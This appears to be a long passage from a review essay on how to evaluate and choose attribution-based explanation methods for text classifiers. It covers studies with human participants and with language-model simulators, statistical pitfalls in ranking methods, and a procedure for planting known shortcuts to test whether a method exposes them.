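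| Texts and words shown | Predictions | Random words | LIME-500 | LIME-5000 | Omission | Signed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, 10 words | Correct | 66.0 | 74.6 | **78.6** | 72.6 | 77.2 |
| Posts, 10 words | Errors | 50.9 | **80.0** | 66.8 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| Posts, 20 words | Correct | 65.6 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 77.8 | **82.8** |
| Posts, 20 words | Errors | 53.2 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 70.9 | **76.8** |
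| Reviews, 10 words | Correct | 56.8 | 82.2 | 89.8 | **92.4** | 90.6 |
| Reviews, 10 words | Errors | 46.8 | 74.8 | 80.0 | **81.3** | 77.4 |
| Reviews, 20 words | Correct | 57.0 | 82.4 | 87.2 | **89.0** | 86.8 |
| Reviews, 20 words | Errors | 42.3 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.7 | **81.3** |

The best method changes in two of the four comparisons. On reviews with 20 words, the signed gradient overtakes omission when the model is wrong, but by only five guesses out of 310.

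The other change, on posts with ten words, is much larger. LIME-5000 leads on correct predictions but comes last of the four real methods on errors, 13 points behind LIME-500, which leads. If all the guesses were independent, that gap would be about 3.2 standard errors. But five workers judged each explanation, and a misleading one could fool all of them. If two workers' answers about the same explanation have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors. It amounts to 29 guesses, so six posts on which every worker was right with LIME-500 and wrong with LIME-5000 could produce it.

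This gap is also the most striking of 24 in the table's error rows, where four methods form six pairs in each of four comparisons. It disappears with 20 words. Comparing the methods post by post would be more precise, but requires the individual guesses.

It is also hard to see why LIME-500 should be better on errors, since it did worse than LIME-5000 on every deletion test. The simplest explanation is chance. The signed gradient did even better than LIME-5000 on most of those tests, and people used it well on errors, which counts against the idea that more faithful highlights contain odd words that confuse people.

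The misclassified posts were also unevenly split, with 35 false negatives and nine false positives. Weighting the two kinds of error equally doesn't change the ranking for ten words. For 20 words, the signed gradient still ranks first, and the other three methods are within a point of each other.

### The share of errors can choose the winner

For posts with ten words, the method with the highest overall accuracy changes with the share of texts the network gets wrong. At the network's real error rate of about 6%, LIME-5000 would be best (77.9%). In Nguyen's sample, with 31% errors, the signed gradient is best (77.1%). If the network were wrong on half the texts, as in the forward test by Hase and Bansal, LIME-500 would be best (77.3%). Each of these leads is less than a point, which is too small to justify choosing one method over another. But readers of a study that reported only one of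 the three figures would not see that the top method depended on the choice of texts.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) point out in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* that when a classifier is more accurate than its users, even an uninformative explanation can raise their accuracy by persuading them to agree with the classifier. They argue that a useful explanation has to help people overturn the classifier's mistakes more often than it makes them reject its correct answers, and that a study needs to include many mistakes to detect this.

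They therefore chose Wikipedia comments so that their classifier would be right about half the time. Participants estimated what share of people would find each comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. Each of the six groups had 80 participants. Those who saw only the classifier's prediction were right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy was 52.4% when all the toxic passages were also highlighted, 52.6% when only the most toxic passage was, and 51.8% when individual toxic words were.

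The highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. Among participants who saw no prediction, highlighting all the toxic passages raised the share of answers that were too low from 28% to 35% and reduced the share that were too high from 18% to 13%. This may be because the method often highlighted nothing in comments that the classifier labelled harmless, so a comment without highlights looked safe. Carton and colleagues asked people to judge the comments, not to predict the classifier's output, so the study can't establish which highlights convey a prediction best. Still, its results show that including many classifier errors doesn't guarantee a difference between methods.

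### Did the workers answer from belief?

The results for errors contradict the suggestion by González and colleagues that Nguyen's workers relied on their prior beliefs alone. Workers who judged the reviews correctly and ignored the highlights would have matched almost none of the network's errors. Nguyen's workers matched between 75% and 81% of them when they saw highlights from the four real methods.

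For those methods, accuracy was 6 to 13 points lower on reviews the classifier got wrong than on those it got right. By the simple model above, workers answered at most about 13% of the reviews from their own opinion. The estimate rises if workers sometimes misjudge reviews. If their opinion matched the gold label for 95% of the correctly classified reviews and 80% of the misclassified ones, the largest share would be 18%, still far from relying on opinion alone.

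On posts, the difference ranged from 12 points for LIME-5000 with ten words to −5 points for LIME-500. The share of answers that come from belief can't be negative, so something else must have affected the LIME-500 result, such as chance or a few unusual posts.

The results for random highlights support the same conclusion. Workers scored only 57% on correct predictions, although they could have scored high by ignoring the highlights and reading the review. Many apparently tried to infer the prediction from highlighted words that contained no information about it.

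In a further experiment, Nguyen replaced two, four, six or eight of the signed gradient's ten words with random ones. With eight replaced, accuracy on reviews fell from 91% to 69% on correct predictions and from 77% to 58% on errors. If workers had relied on their own reading when the highlights got worse, accuracy should have fallen much less on the correct predictions.

The instructions may explain why workers relied so heavily on the highlights. There was no training phase, but workers had to pass a quiz before starting, and one in five later items was a test question, usually with an explanation of the right answer. These questions had obvious answers (one showed a review with only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted), and some involved model errors. They taught workers to infer the predicted class from the highlighted words.

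Belief may still have mattered more for the posts. When the network classified posts correctly, workers scored 66% with random highlights, and the four real methods beat that by an average of only 11 points. When it was wrong, they beat random highlights by an average of 21 points. Nguyen concludes that errors are the most revealing, because a good explanation has to convince workers that the network made a mistake. For reviews, though, the leads were similar, at 31 points on correct predictions and 34 on errors.

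### When a good score misleads people

Nguyen also checked whether explanations with better deletion scores helped more workers guess correctly. The table gives the rank correlation between each explanation's score and the share of workers who were right. If better scores do go with more correct guesses, the correlation should be negative for the switching point and positive for the AOPC.

| Outcome | Reviews: switching point | Reviews: AOPC | Posts: switching point | Posts: AOPC |
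|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| True negative | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| False positive | −0.08 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| False negative | −0.28 | 0.37 | −0.18 | 0.34 |

Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, though most are below 0.3. For reviews, the AOPC correlation is stronger on errors than on correct predictions, perhaps because workers can't rely on their own judgement when the classifier is wrong. The switching point doesn't follow this pattern, since its weakest correlation for reviews is on false positives. For true positives among the posts, the correlations for both measures have the wrong sign, so explanations with better deletion scores led to worse guesses.

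One post from the atheism newsgroup shows how this can happen. The network confidently assigned it to Christianity, and the explanation highlighted words including "thanks", "mail", "question" and "seminary". Deleting a few of these words changed the prediction, so the explanation had a good switching point. All the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, but few people would know that about "thanks" or "mail", and workers guessed atheism. Nguyen suggests also showing the evidence against the prediction, which here included "atheism" and "atheists". The network had also learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive film reviews, and most workers misread an explanation that contained both names.

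The network's confidence also obscures the relationship between deletion scores and human accuracy. When the network is confident, more words must be deleted to change its prediction, so the explanation gets a worse switching point, but workers also guess the prediction more accurately. Nguyen therefore fitted a regression to all 1,620 combinations of review, method and number of words, controlling for the network's confidence and the prediction outcome. Workers' accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the switching point. At the same switching point and confidence, workers were right 13 percentage points more often on true positives than on false negatives.

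The regression explained only 18% of the variation. It also included the random highlights, which did badly on every measure, so part of the association may only show that any real method is better than random words.

The automatic measures were better at ranking whole methods than at ranking individual explanations. When the results for 10 and 20 words are combined, the workers' ranking on correctly classified posts is identical to the ranking by switching point. On misclassified posts, the rank correlation falls to 0.6 because LIME-5000 drops from second place to fourth. For reviews, the workers' ranking on correct predictions is identical to the ranking by AOPC, and on incorrect ones the correlation is 0.9. The rankings have only five entries each and several near-ties, so the perfect matches are partly luck.

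### How this compares with the reading-comprehension experiment

Nguyen used one network throughout, whereas González and colleagues switched models in 2021, and the switch may also have changed how faithful each method was. Even with one network, a method could be less faithful on the texts the network misclassifies.

The 2021 experiment had very few people in each group, while the 2018 experiment had hundreds of workers but few misclassified texts.

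The workers' task also differed. In the 2021 study, participants could learn the model's rule from its answers. In the 2018 study, the network's errors followed no single rule, and workers got feedback only on the test questions, which were about a different model. The 2018 study therefore measures how well people read a single explanation, while the 2021 study also measures how quickly they learn.

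Other studies of text classifiers add little. Lu and colleagues' results for misclassified texts don't show which method best conveyed the prediction. When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to recognise a prediction, LIME lost its lead on misclassified texts only when the texts were reviews, and by just 0.02.

The text-classification evidence therefore only weakly supports the 2021 reversal. The one large change in Nguyen's results depends on 44 posts and disappears when workers see 20 words. Workers' beliefs also seem to have influenced most guesses too little to determine the ranking.

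## Do language models that stand in for people avoid the problem?

Language models that stand in for people have a similar weakness. They can predict many of a classifier's outputs by classifying the texts themselves, so explanations barely change their scores. Hiding the class names prevents this, but then an explanation can score well just by revealing them. The broadest test with such models could not distinguish between ten attribution methods, and there is little evidence that these models would rank methods as people do.

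### Students that learn from explanations

Automated simulatability measures how well one model predicts another model's outputs with and without explanations. Pruthi and colleagues developed an early version using student models, and they compare the idea to graduate admissions. If a committee explains its past decisions, future applicants should get better at predicting its next ones, but a generic remark about the large number of applications wouldn't help them.

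The student models received explanations only during training. This guards against label leakage, where an explanation reveals the answer without showing how the model reached it. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues invented a useless explanation that marks the first 10% of a review's words if the classifier predicted "positive" and the next 10% if it predicted "negative". Anyone who saw it during the test could work out every answer. A BERT student trained on 2,000 reviews scored 88.3% when its training included these explanations and 92.6% when it included none.

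An alternative from 2020, leakage-adjusted simulatability, keeps the explanations in the test. It scores explanations that reveal the label separately from those that don't, then averages the two results. Pruthi and colleagues point out that this average is undefined if every explanation reveals the label.

The students never saw a gold label, but they could still do well by learning to judge sentiment. The classifier was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student with perfect judgement would have agreed with it on about 93.5%. In the same setting, students scored 93.6% with integrated gradients and 95.2% with attention. To reach 95.2%, a student must have matched at least a quarter of the classifier's errors, assuming the classifier was equally accurate on the students' test reviews.

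A method's ranking may also depend on how well its scores suit the student model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attribution scores directly into the attention mechanism of a student that learned to translate. Attention was among the three most helpful methods, while integrated gradients, which had done well with Pruthi's students, helped less, and less consistently. The student also benefited more from scores that another network of the same general type could easily reproduce.

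That experiment deliberately allowed leakage. The researchers computed the scores from the finished translation and gave them to the student while it translated. The scores show which source words matter for each word of the translation, so they also show how long the translation is. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the results only to compare methods.

### From students to simulators

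*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained student with a simulator, a general language model that gets all its information in a prompt. The prompt describes the task and gives 20 texts and the classifier's predictions for them, with or without explanations. The simulator then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, which come without explanations.

They tested concept-based explanations, which break a classifier's internal representation into directions called concepts. The prompt lists the words that activate each concept most strongly and how much the concept counts for or against each class. More than 23,000 prompts to GPT-4o-mini cost about $7, far less than a human study of any useful size.

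Non-negative matrix factorisation produced the most helpful concepts, and it also came first with two versions of Gemini as simulators. Two other techniques did worse than no explanation. But when the prompts contained the real class names, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with and without explanations. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself, so they added prompts that hid the names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". The explanations clearly helped with these prompts.

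### Four simulators and three kinds of explanation

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues examined both kinds of prompt more closely. They used six datasets, including film reviews, news items and short biographies labelled by occupation. Besides concepts, they tested feature attributions and rationales (written reasons for a prediction). A separate language model wrote the rationales, so they may have had little to do with how the classifier worked.

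The simulators were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Some prompts gave them only the task and the class names, some added 20 examples with the classifier's predictions, and some added explanations as well.

The classifier was right on half of the texts and wrong on the other half. Write $c$ for the share of its correct predictions that a simulator matches, and $e$ for the share of its errors that the simulator matches:

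$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}e$$

A simulator that always gave the gold label would match every correct prediction and no errors, so it would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the class names. Even if they matched every correct prediction, a score above 0.7 means they also matched more than 40% of the errors.

They did this without any examples of the classifier's behaviour. Most likely, the simulators misread the same texts as the classifier, or some gold labels were debatable. For example, if a surgeon's biography mostly describes running a clinic, both models might answer "physician".

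Balancing right and wrong predictions therefore doesn't fully control for prior beliefs, because their effect depends on how often the classifier gives the answer the participant expects, and that answer can be wrong. The same may apply to human studies. Hase and Bansal's students scored 63% on balanced text items before seeing any explanations, though they had already seen examples.

The simulators behaved differently on the longer film reviews. Given only the task and class names, all four gave the gold label more than 90% of the time, but they matched the classifier's predictions only about half the time and missed nearly all of its errors.

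### How much did the explanations add?

Concepts usually raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by one to three percentage points. Attributions produced a significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales for none of the four. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation. It also agreed with the classifiers less often overall, so it may have been too weak for the task.

Most predictions stayed the same whatever the prompt contained, and any two kinds of prompt led to the same answer 77% to 90% of the time. If two prompts agree on 80% of the texts and one scores two points higher, as many as 11% of the answers may have improved while 9% got worse. A small gain can therefore result from many changes that mostly cancel out.

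The quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one technique used words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" to describe a concept for "dentist". Another used "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Qwen's average score was 0.712 with both techniques.

The most relevant result for choosing an attribution method is a comparison of ten methods with Qwen as the simulator. LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was statistically significant.

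Poché and colleagues propose that simulators rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task. Explanations helped most on an emotion dataset with labels as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulators did worse without explanations than they did on other datasets. This fits the proposal but doesn't prove that the simulators didn't use the explanations elsewhere.

The explanations may also have contained little useful information. Knowing which words mattered in 20 texts may not help anyone predict the output for a new text. People also gained little from explanations in similar tests by Hase and Bansal and by Pruthi and colleagues. All four simulators were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. A stronger model might make better use of the explanations, but it would also be better at classifying the texts without them.

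### When an explanation gives away the names

If the classes are called "Class_0" and "Class_1", a simulator can't classify a biography until it works out which class is which, which it is supposed to do from the examples and explanations. To show what can go wrong, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose concepts are just the class names, so the explanation for a text that the classifier labelled "surgeon" is "surgeon".

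With the real names visible, this baseline was no better than no explanation. With the names hidden, it beat every other concept method. On average, it led the best of them, a sparse autoencoder, by 2.2 percentage points, and it led no explanation by 13.8 points. Once a simulator can translate "Class_0" into "surgeon", it can again classify the texts itself.

Genuine explanations also reveal the class names. "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify the dentist class almost as clearly as the word "dentist", so removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem. When the names were hidden, explanations from the sparse autoencoder scored about 12 points higher than giving no explanation, but nobody knows how much of that gain came from describing the classifier and how much from identifying the classes. The 2025 ranking has the same problem, because the explanations in that study clearly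 helped only when the names were hidden.

### Highlighted text or written reasoning?

Newer language models can write out their own reasoning. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether this reasoning is more useful than attributions, using 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The explanations were for versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

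The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received the first question and the model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

An attribution method related to SHAP picked the most influential sentence in the passage and the most influential word within it. Hong and Roth put these into fixed phrases, such as "The model mainly relies on", or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them more fluently. The models also generated their own explanations, either by justifying an answer they had already given or by reasoning step by step before answering. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of second answers that the simulator predicted exactly.

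| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

One of the published examples shows why single words didn't help. Asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model answers "Arthur Woolf". The most influential word is "Arthur", which the simulator already has from the answer. The most influential sentence also says that Woolf was a British engineer who in 1804 invented a way to reduce heating and cooling. That sentence would answer the second question if it were about this invention. The fluent rewrite left the invention out.

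### Did the explanations describe the model or the passage?

Hong and Roth describe the simulator as reading the passage, but their published prompts don't include it. If those prompts are complete, the simulator had to guess facts that the model could look up, and any explanation that quoted the passage would help. That would explain much of the ranking even if the explanations showed nothing about how the model behaves.

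One example looks like this kind of leakage. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator at first guessed 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

In another case, the simulator predicted the model's answer wrongly because the reasoning led it to a better one. The question was who had killed Tugh Temür, but according to the reasoning, Kusala was the man who was poisoned. The simulator changed its prediction from "El Temür" to no answer, which seems right. The model did not account for this mismatch and answered "El Temür".

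In one of Hong and Roth's several controls, a sentence picked at random from the passage raised accuracy for Llama by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. The choice of sentence therefore matters, but the most influential sentence for one question may often contain the answer to a similar question about the same passage. A stronger control would use a sentence chosen by someone who had read the passage and the first question but knew nothing about the model. In Lu and Ma's experiment, GPT-4 had no access to the classifier, yet its guesses about which words were important beat several attribution methods.

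The second control gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Averaged over the three models, a model's own reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by 21.5 points, and another model's reasoning raised it by 19.6. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which model did the reasoning. Some of this could come from habits the three models share, but most of it probably comes from information about the passage.

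The third control used a different simulator, DeepSeek-R1, to predict Llama's answers. Reasoning still gave the largest gain, at 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. GPT-5-mini was also sensitive to how the explanation was presented. Adding one word to the sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, even though the explanation still contained the whole sentence.

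Finally, Hong and Roth trained a smaller student model on the explanations, then tested it without the explanations. Unlike the simulator, the student could read the passage. Training on attributions that used the fixed phrases changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, so these attributions lost their advantage. Training on step-by-step reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. This gain can't come from leakage during the test, but practice with worked reasoning might also make a student better at answering questions in general.

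Written reasoning therefore has an advantage in this kind of test, but when the aim is to learn about a particular model, that advantage is much smaller than the first table suggests. The evidence that attributions help simulators is even weaker.

### Would people give the same ranking?

None of the simulator experiments described here tested people on the same explanations. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models' results correlated highly with human performance, but acknowledge that nobody has shown people would rank the concept methods the same way.

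The small human test by Pruthi and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, but it found no significant differences between methods, so it neither supports nor contradicts the ranking from their student models.

Agreement between simulators is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In the 2026 test, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 all made the same prediction in about 85% of cases. They learned from similar text, so they may share expectations and mistakes. A fourth such model would give researchers less information than a fourth independent participant.

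People and language models can also react to the same explanation in opposite ways. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers to 100 commonsense questions. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. The argument for this answer was that a bedroom is quiet and private, and the argument against it was that many people share a bedroom.

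People and 17 language models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average change in rating compared with seeing no argument, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Argument and answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a correct answer | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| For a wrong answer | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
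| Against a correct answer | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Against a wrong answer | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |

People and models both changed their ratings in response to arguments that contained no new evidence about the situation. But an argument for a correct answer lowered people's ratings of it and raised the models' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues at length that an obvious answer is plausible, people infer that it is only plausible and not very likely. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of human raters may also have contributed to the drop in people's ratings.

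The study gives a reason to doubt that simulators can substitute for people when the explanations are written rationales. A rationale that supports a correct prediction could make a simulator more confident in that prediction but a person less confident. However, the study measured plausibility, not how well anyone could predict a model.

### Is the shortcut a form of belief bias?

Simulators and people both fall back on their own answers, and instructions don't reliably prevent this. Students tested by Evans and colleagues accepted believable but invalid conclusions despite clear instructions. When Poché and colleagues told Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", its scores generally fell.

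Unlike Nguyen's workers, who relied heavily on highlights, even random ones, the simulators of 2026 mostly gave the same answers with or without explanations. This difference is partly due to the design of the tests, since Nguyen's workers saw an explanation of the text they were judging and the simulators did not. In Hong and Roth's test, the explanations supplied facts that the simulator lacked, and it often changed its predictions. So simulators can use explanations, but they seem to do so mainly when they can't answer well without them.

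People also change during an experiment, as the participants without explanations did in the 2021 study by González and colleagues. The 2026 simulators handled each new text separately and were given at most the same 20 examples each time, so they could not get bored or learn from feedback on earlier guesses.

A simulator's expectations are much easier to measure than a person's. A simulator can label the same text with and without an explanation, and its first answer won't affect its second, whereas a person who has already judged a text can't judge it afresh. Researchers can therefore find the texts where the simulator's label without an explanation differs from the classifier's output, and check whether an explanation changes that label. The 2026 study instead chose texts by the gold label, which leaves in many classifier errors that the simulator would have predicted without an explanation.

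## How should a method be tested and chosen?

Published rankings of explanation methods vary so much with the model, the texts and the settings that anyone choosing a method should test the candidates on their own model. The right test depends on the purpose. To find a model's faults, one can plant a fault and check which method exposes it, which requires no human judges. If the explanations are meant to help people decide whether to rely on an output, one has to measure those decisions. In most studies that have done this, people made only slightly better decisions with an explanation than with the prediction alone.

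### Start with the purpose

| Purpose | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a model's faults | Whether the method ranks a planted fault highest | Agreement with human rationales |
| Justifying an output | Whether readers can predict what would have changed it | Ratings of how convincing the explanation is |
| Deciding whether to rely on an output | How often people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones | Overall accuracy on a sample with few errors |

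For a developer looking for faults in a model, the most valuable explanation may be one that no sensible reader would expect. Scoring explanations by their agreement with human rationales penalizes explanations of this kind.

An explanation meant to justify an output needs a different test. Suppose a classifier removes someone's comment as toxic and the explanation highlights one word. The commenter will probably infer that the comment would have been acceptable without that word. Counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the model's output for an edited text, tests this kind of inference.

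Ratings are easier to collect but are a poor guide to usefulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with how well those participants predicted a simulated AI's behaviour only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings can still help improve how explanations are displayed. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, most participants judged word highlighting negatively, and one asked for a short note on why the highlighted words were relevant.

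Each candidate should be a method together with its settings, such as LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the input, because settings can matter more than the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist built around five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the network.

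### Planting a fault

Bastings and colleagues set out their test with planted tokens as a procedure that anyone who can retrain their classifier could follow:

1. Choose a type of shortcut that the model might learn.
2. Add texts containing the shortcut to the training data, with labels that follow the shortcut, and make a test set in which every text contains it.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
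4. Check that the first model gets nearly all the planted test texts right and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Run every candidate method on the first model.
6. Measure how highly each method ranks the planted tokens.

The two models should also be about equally accurate on ordinary texts. In these experiments, the planted shortcuts lowered that accuracy by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points for any combination of network and dataset.

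The researchers planted three types of shortcut. In the first and simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear together and the one that comes first determines the label. Real classifiers also learn shortcuts that involve several words. Some film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone doesn't indicate what the reviewer thought of the film.

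The table shows the share of each method's top-ranked tokens that were planted, for film reviews. The baseline for integrated gradients was mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
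| LIME (3,000 copies) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

With one planted token, all four methods were perfect on the LSTM, so the easiest test did not distinguish them. With two planted tokens, the vanilla gradient was the best method for BERT but found only about half of the tokens in the LSTM. Gradient times input was the best method on one LSTM shortcut and the worst on another. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let signals skip layers. For BERT, they recommend the vanilla gradient with the L2 norm when the suspected fault is a simple combination of words.

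They also measured how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find every planted token. For the LSTM on toxic comments with an ordered pair, two versions of the vanilla gradient had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60). But a reader would have to check 13 tokens on average with the first and 21 with the second, so the second was less useful for finding the whole shortcut, despite its slightly higher precision.

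Each result comes from a single training run, which is a weakness. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six attribution methods, partly on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, and found that a method's preference for certain words or positions can depend on the random seed used in training. Anyone following the procedure should therefore train several copies of the model with different random seeds. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also used attribution methods to detect shortcuts, comparing LIME and integrated gradients with a new method that traces each word's effect through particular attention heads.

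Planted tokens are more clear-cut than most real faults, so a method that finds them may still miss a model's reliance on tone or sentence structure. The procedure also requires retraining the model, which isn't possible for many commercial models. A high rank shows only that the method marked the token, not that a person would notice it or understand why it matters.

### Controlling for prior belief

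Tests for the other two purposes need participants, who bring their own expectations. The simplest control is a group that sees no explanations, which shows how well people do from prior beliefs and practice alone. Hase and Bansal instead tested each student twice, which controls for differences between people but not for the effect of practice.

Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none can't show that the content of the explanation mattered, because any highlighting might make people read more carefully. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Similar examples and LIME highlights reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlights on random words. A group that sees random highlights is therefore worth including. *Sparks of Explainability* used a similar control for image classifiers,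 a map that marked visually striking regions but contained no information about the model.

When a test measures how people rely on a model's predictions, the comparison group should also see the model's confidence. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, point out that many studies leave out this simple but stronger baseline.

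Including more model errors in a test makes it harder for people to predict the model's output just by giving the correct answer. A random sample of 100 texts contains only about ten errors if the model is right 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal chose texts so that half the model's predictions were wrong, and checked that the students taking part understood this. But people who know that a model is wrong half the time may trust it less than they would in normal use.

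A sample of a model's errors may also contain many labelling mistakes. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave people contract questions that a model had got wrong, and some participants disputed the labels. One of the researchers checked 29 of these questions and changed the labels of 11, which raised the participants' F1 score on the 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. Researchers should therefore check the labels of all errors before using them in a study.

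A deliberately weak model produces many more outputs that people don't expect. González and colleagues used one that followed an odd rule, but replacing the model may also have changed how faithful each explanation method was. The mixed training used by Bastings and colleagues can avoid this problem. Their models behaved normally on ordinary texts and followed the shortcut on texts with planted tokens, so one model could supply both expected and unexpected outputs. A method might still be less faithful on the texts with planted tokens, but those tokens make this easy to check.

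Fictitious domains go further, because people have no prior beliefs about them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants saw a randomly fluctuating line with a hidden peak or valley, and a simulated AI classified the line by which one it contained. Participants clearly needed the highlights to succeed, but the task involved no reading. A milder version uses real but unfamiliar data. *CoAX* (2026) used data on wine quality, forest cover and income to reduce the influence of prior knowledge, although most people surely have beliefs about how education relates to income.

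Feedback during practice lets people replace their first expectations with knowledge of the model. In the experiment with hidden peaks, participants learned the AI's answer after each of 20 practice items, but not during the 20 test items. The group with fully correct highlights was reliably above chance by the seventh practice item. Fixing the length of practice in advance prevents researchers from choosing a cut-off after seeing the results. Feedback can teach people about the model even without explanations, so the comparison group needs the same feedback.

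Finally, researchers can record each participant's own answer before showing any help. Without it, a participant who gives the same wrong answer as the model seems to have trusted it blindly, even if they would have made that mistake alone. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe two measures that avoid this problem:

$$\text{switching} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, model right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, model right}}$$

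$$\text{holding} = \frac{\text{first answer right, model wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, model wrong}}$$

Good support raises both. An explanation that only makes people more trusting raises switching and lowers holding.

Asking people for a first answer takes time, and they may defend that answer because they have already given it. Asking how familiar they are with the topic is quicker but less informative. In a fact-checking study in Sun's thesis, people with some knowledge of a claim said they relied more on what they knew, but they agreed with the AI about as often as people with no knowledge of it.

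### Scoring the unexpected outputs separately

Participants' first answers also show on which items their beliefs disagree with the model. Model errors are only a rough guide to this disagreement. If a study did not collect first answers, the most common answer in the group without explanations can be used instead.

The invented results below show the percentage of people who correctly predicted the model's output. Each figure in the first two columns comes from 200 answers, each from a different person. The last column combines the first two for a model that gives the expected answer 90% of the time.

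| Display | Expected outputs | Unexpected outputs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 48 | 85.8 |
| Method B | 87 | 60 | 84.3 |
| No explanation | 92 | 6 | 83.4 |

A has the best combined score, but neither method helps much by that measure. When unexpected outputs are scored separately, both methods help people a great deal, and B leads by 12 points.

To say that the ranking changed, a researcher needs an interaction test, which asks whether the gap between the methods differs between the two kinds of item. B's lead is −3 points on expected outputs and 12 on unexpected ones, so it changes by 15. The standard errors of the two gaps are 3.2 and 4.9 points, which makes the standard error of the change

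$$\sqrt{3.2^2 + 4.9^2} \approx 5.9$$

The change is about 2.5 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

Testing each gap separately isn't enough. Suppose A had scored 88 and B 90 on expected outputs. B would then lead on both kinds of item, but significantly on only one. Its lead would differ between the two by 10 points, or 1.7 standard errors, which isn't good evidence that the difference between the methods depends on the kind of item.

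Even a significant interaction doesn't prove a reversal, since the gap between the methods may only have grown or shrunk. A reversal also requires each method to lead by more than chance would explain where it seems to be best. In the table, B's lead on unexpected outputs is large enough, but A's three-point lead on expected ones is not. The data would support choosing B to anticipate unexpected outputs, but they don't show which method is better for expected ones.

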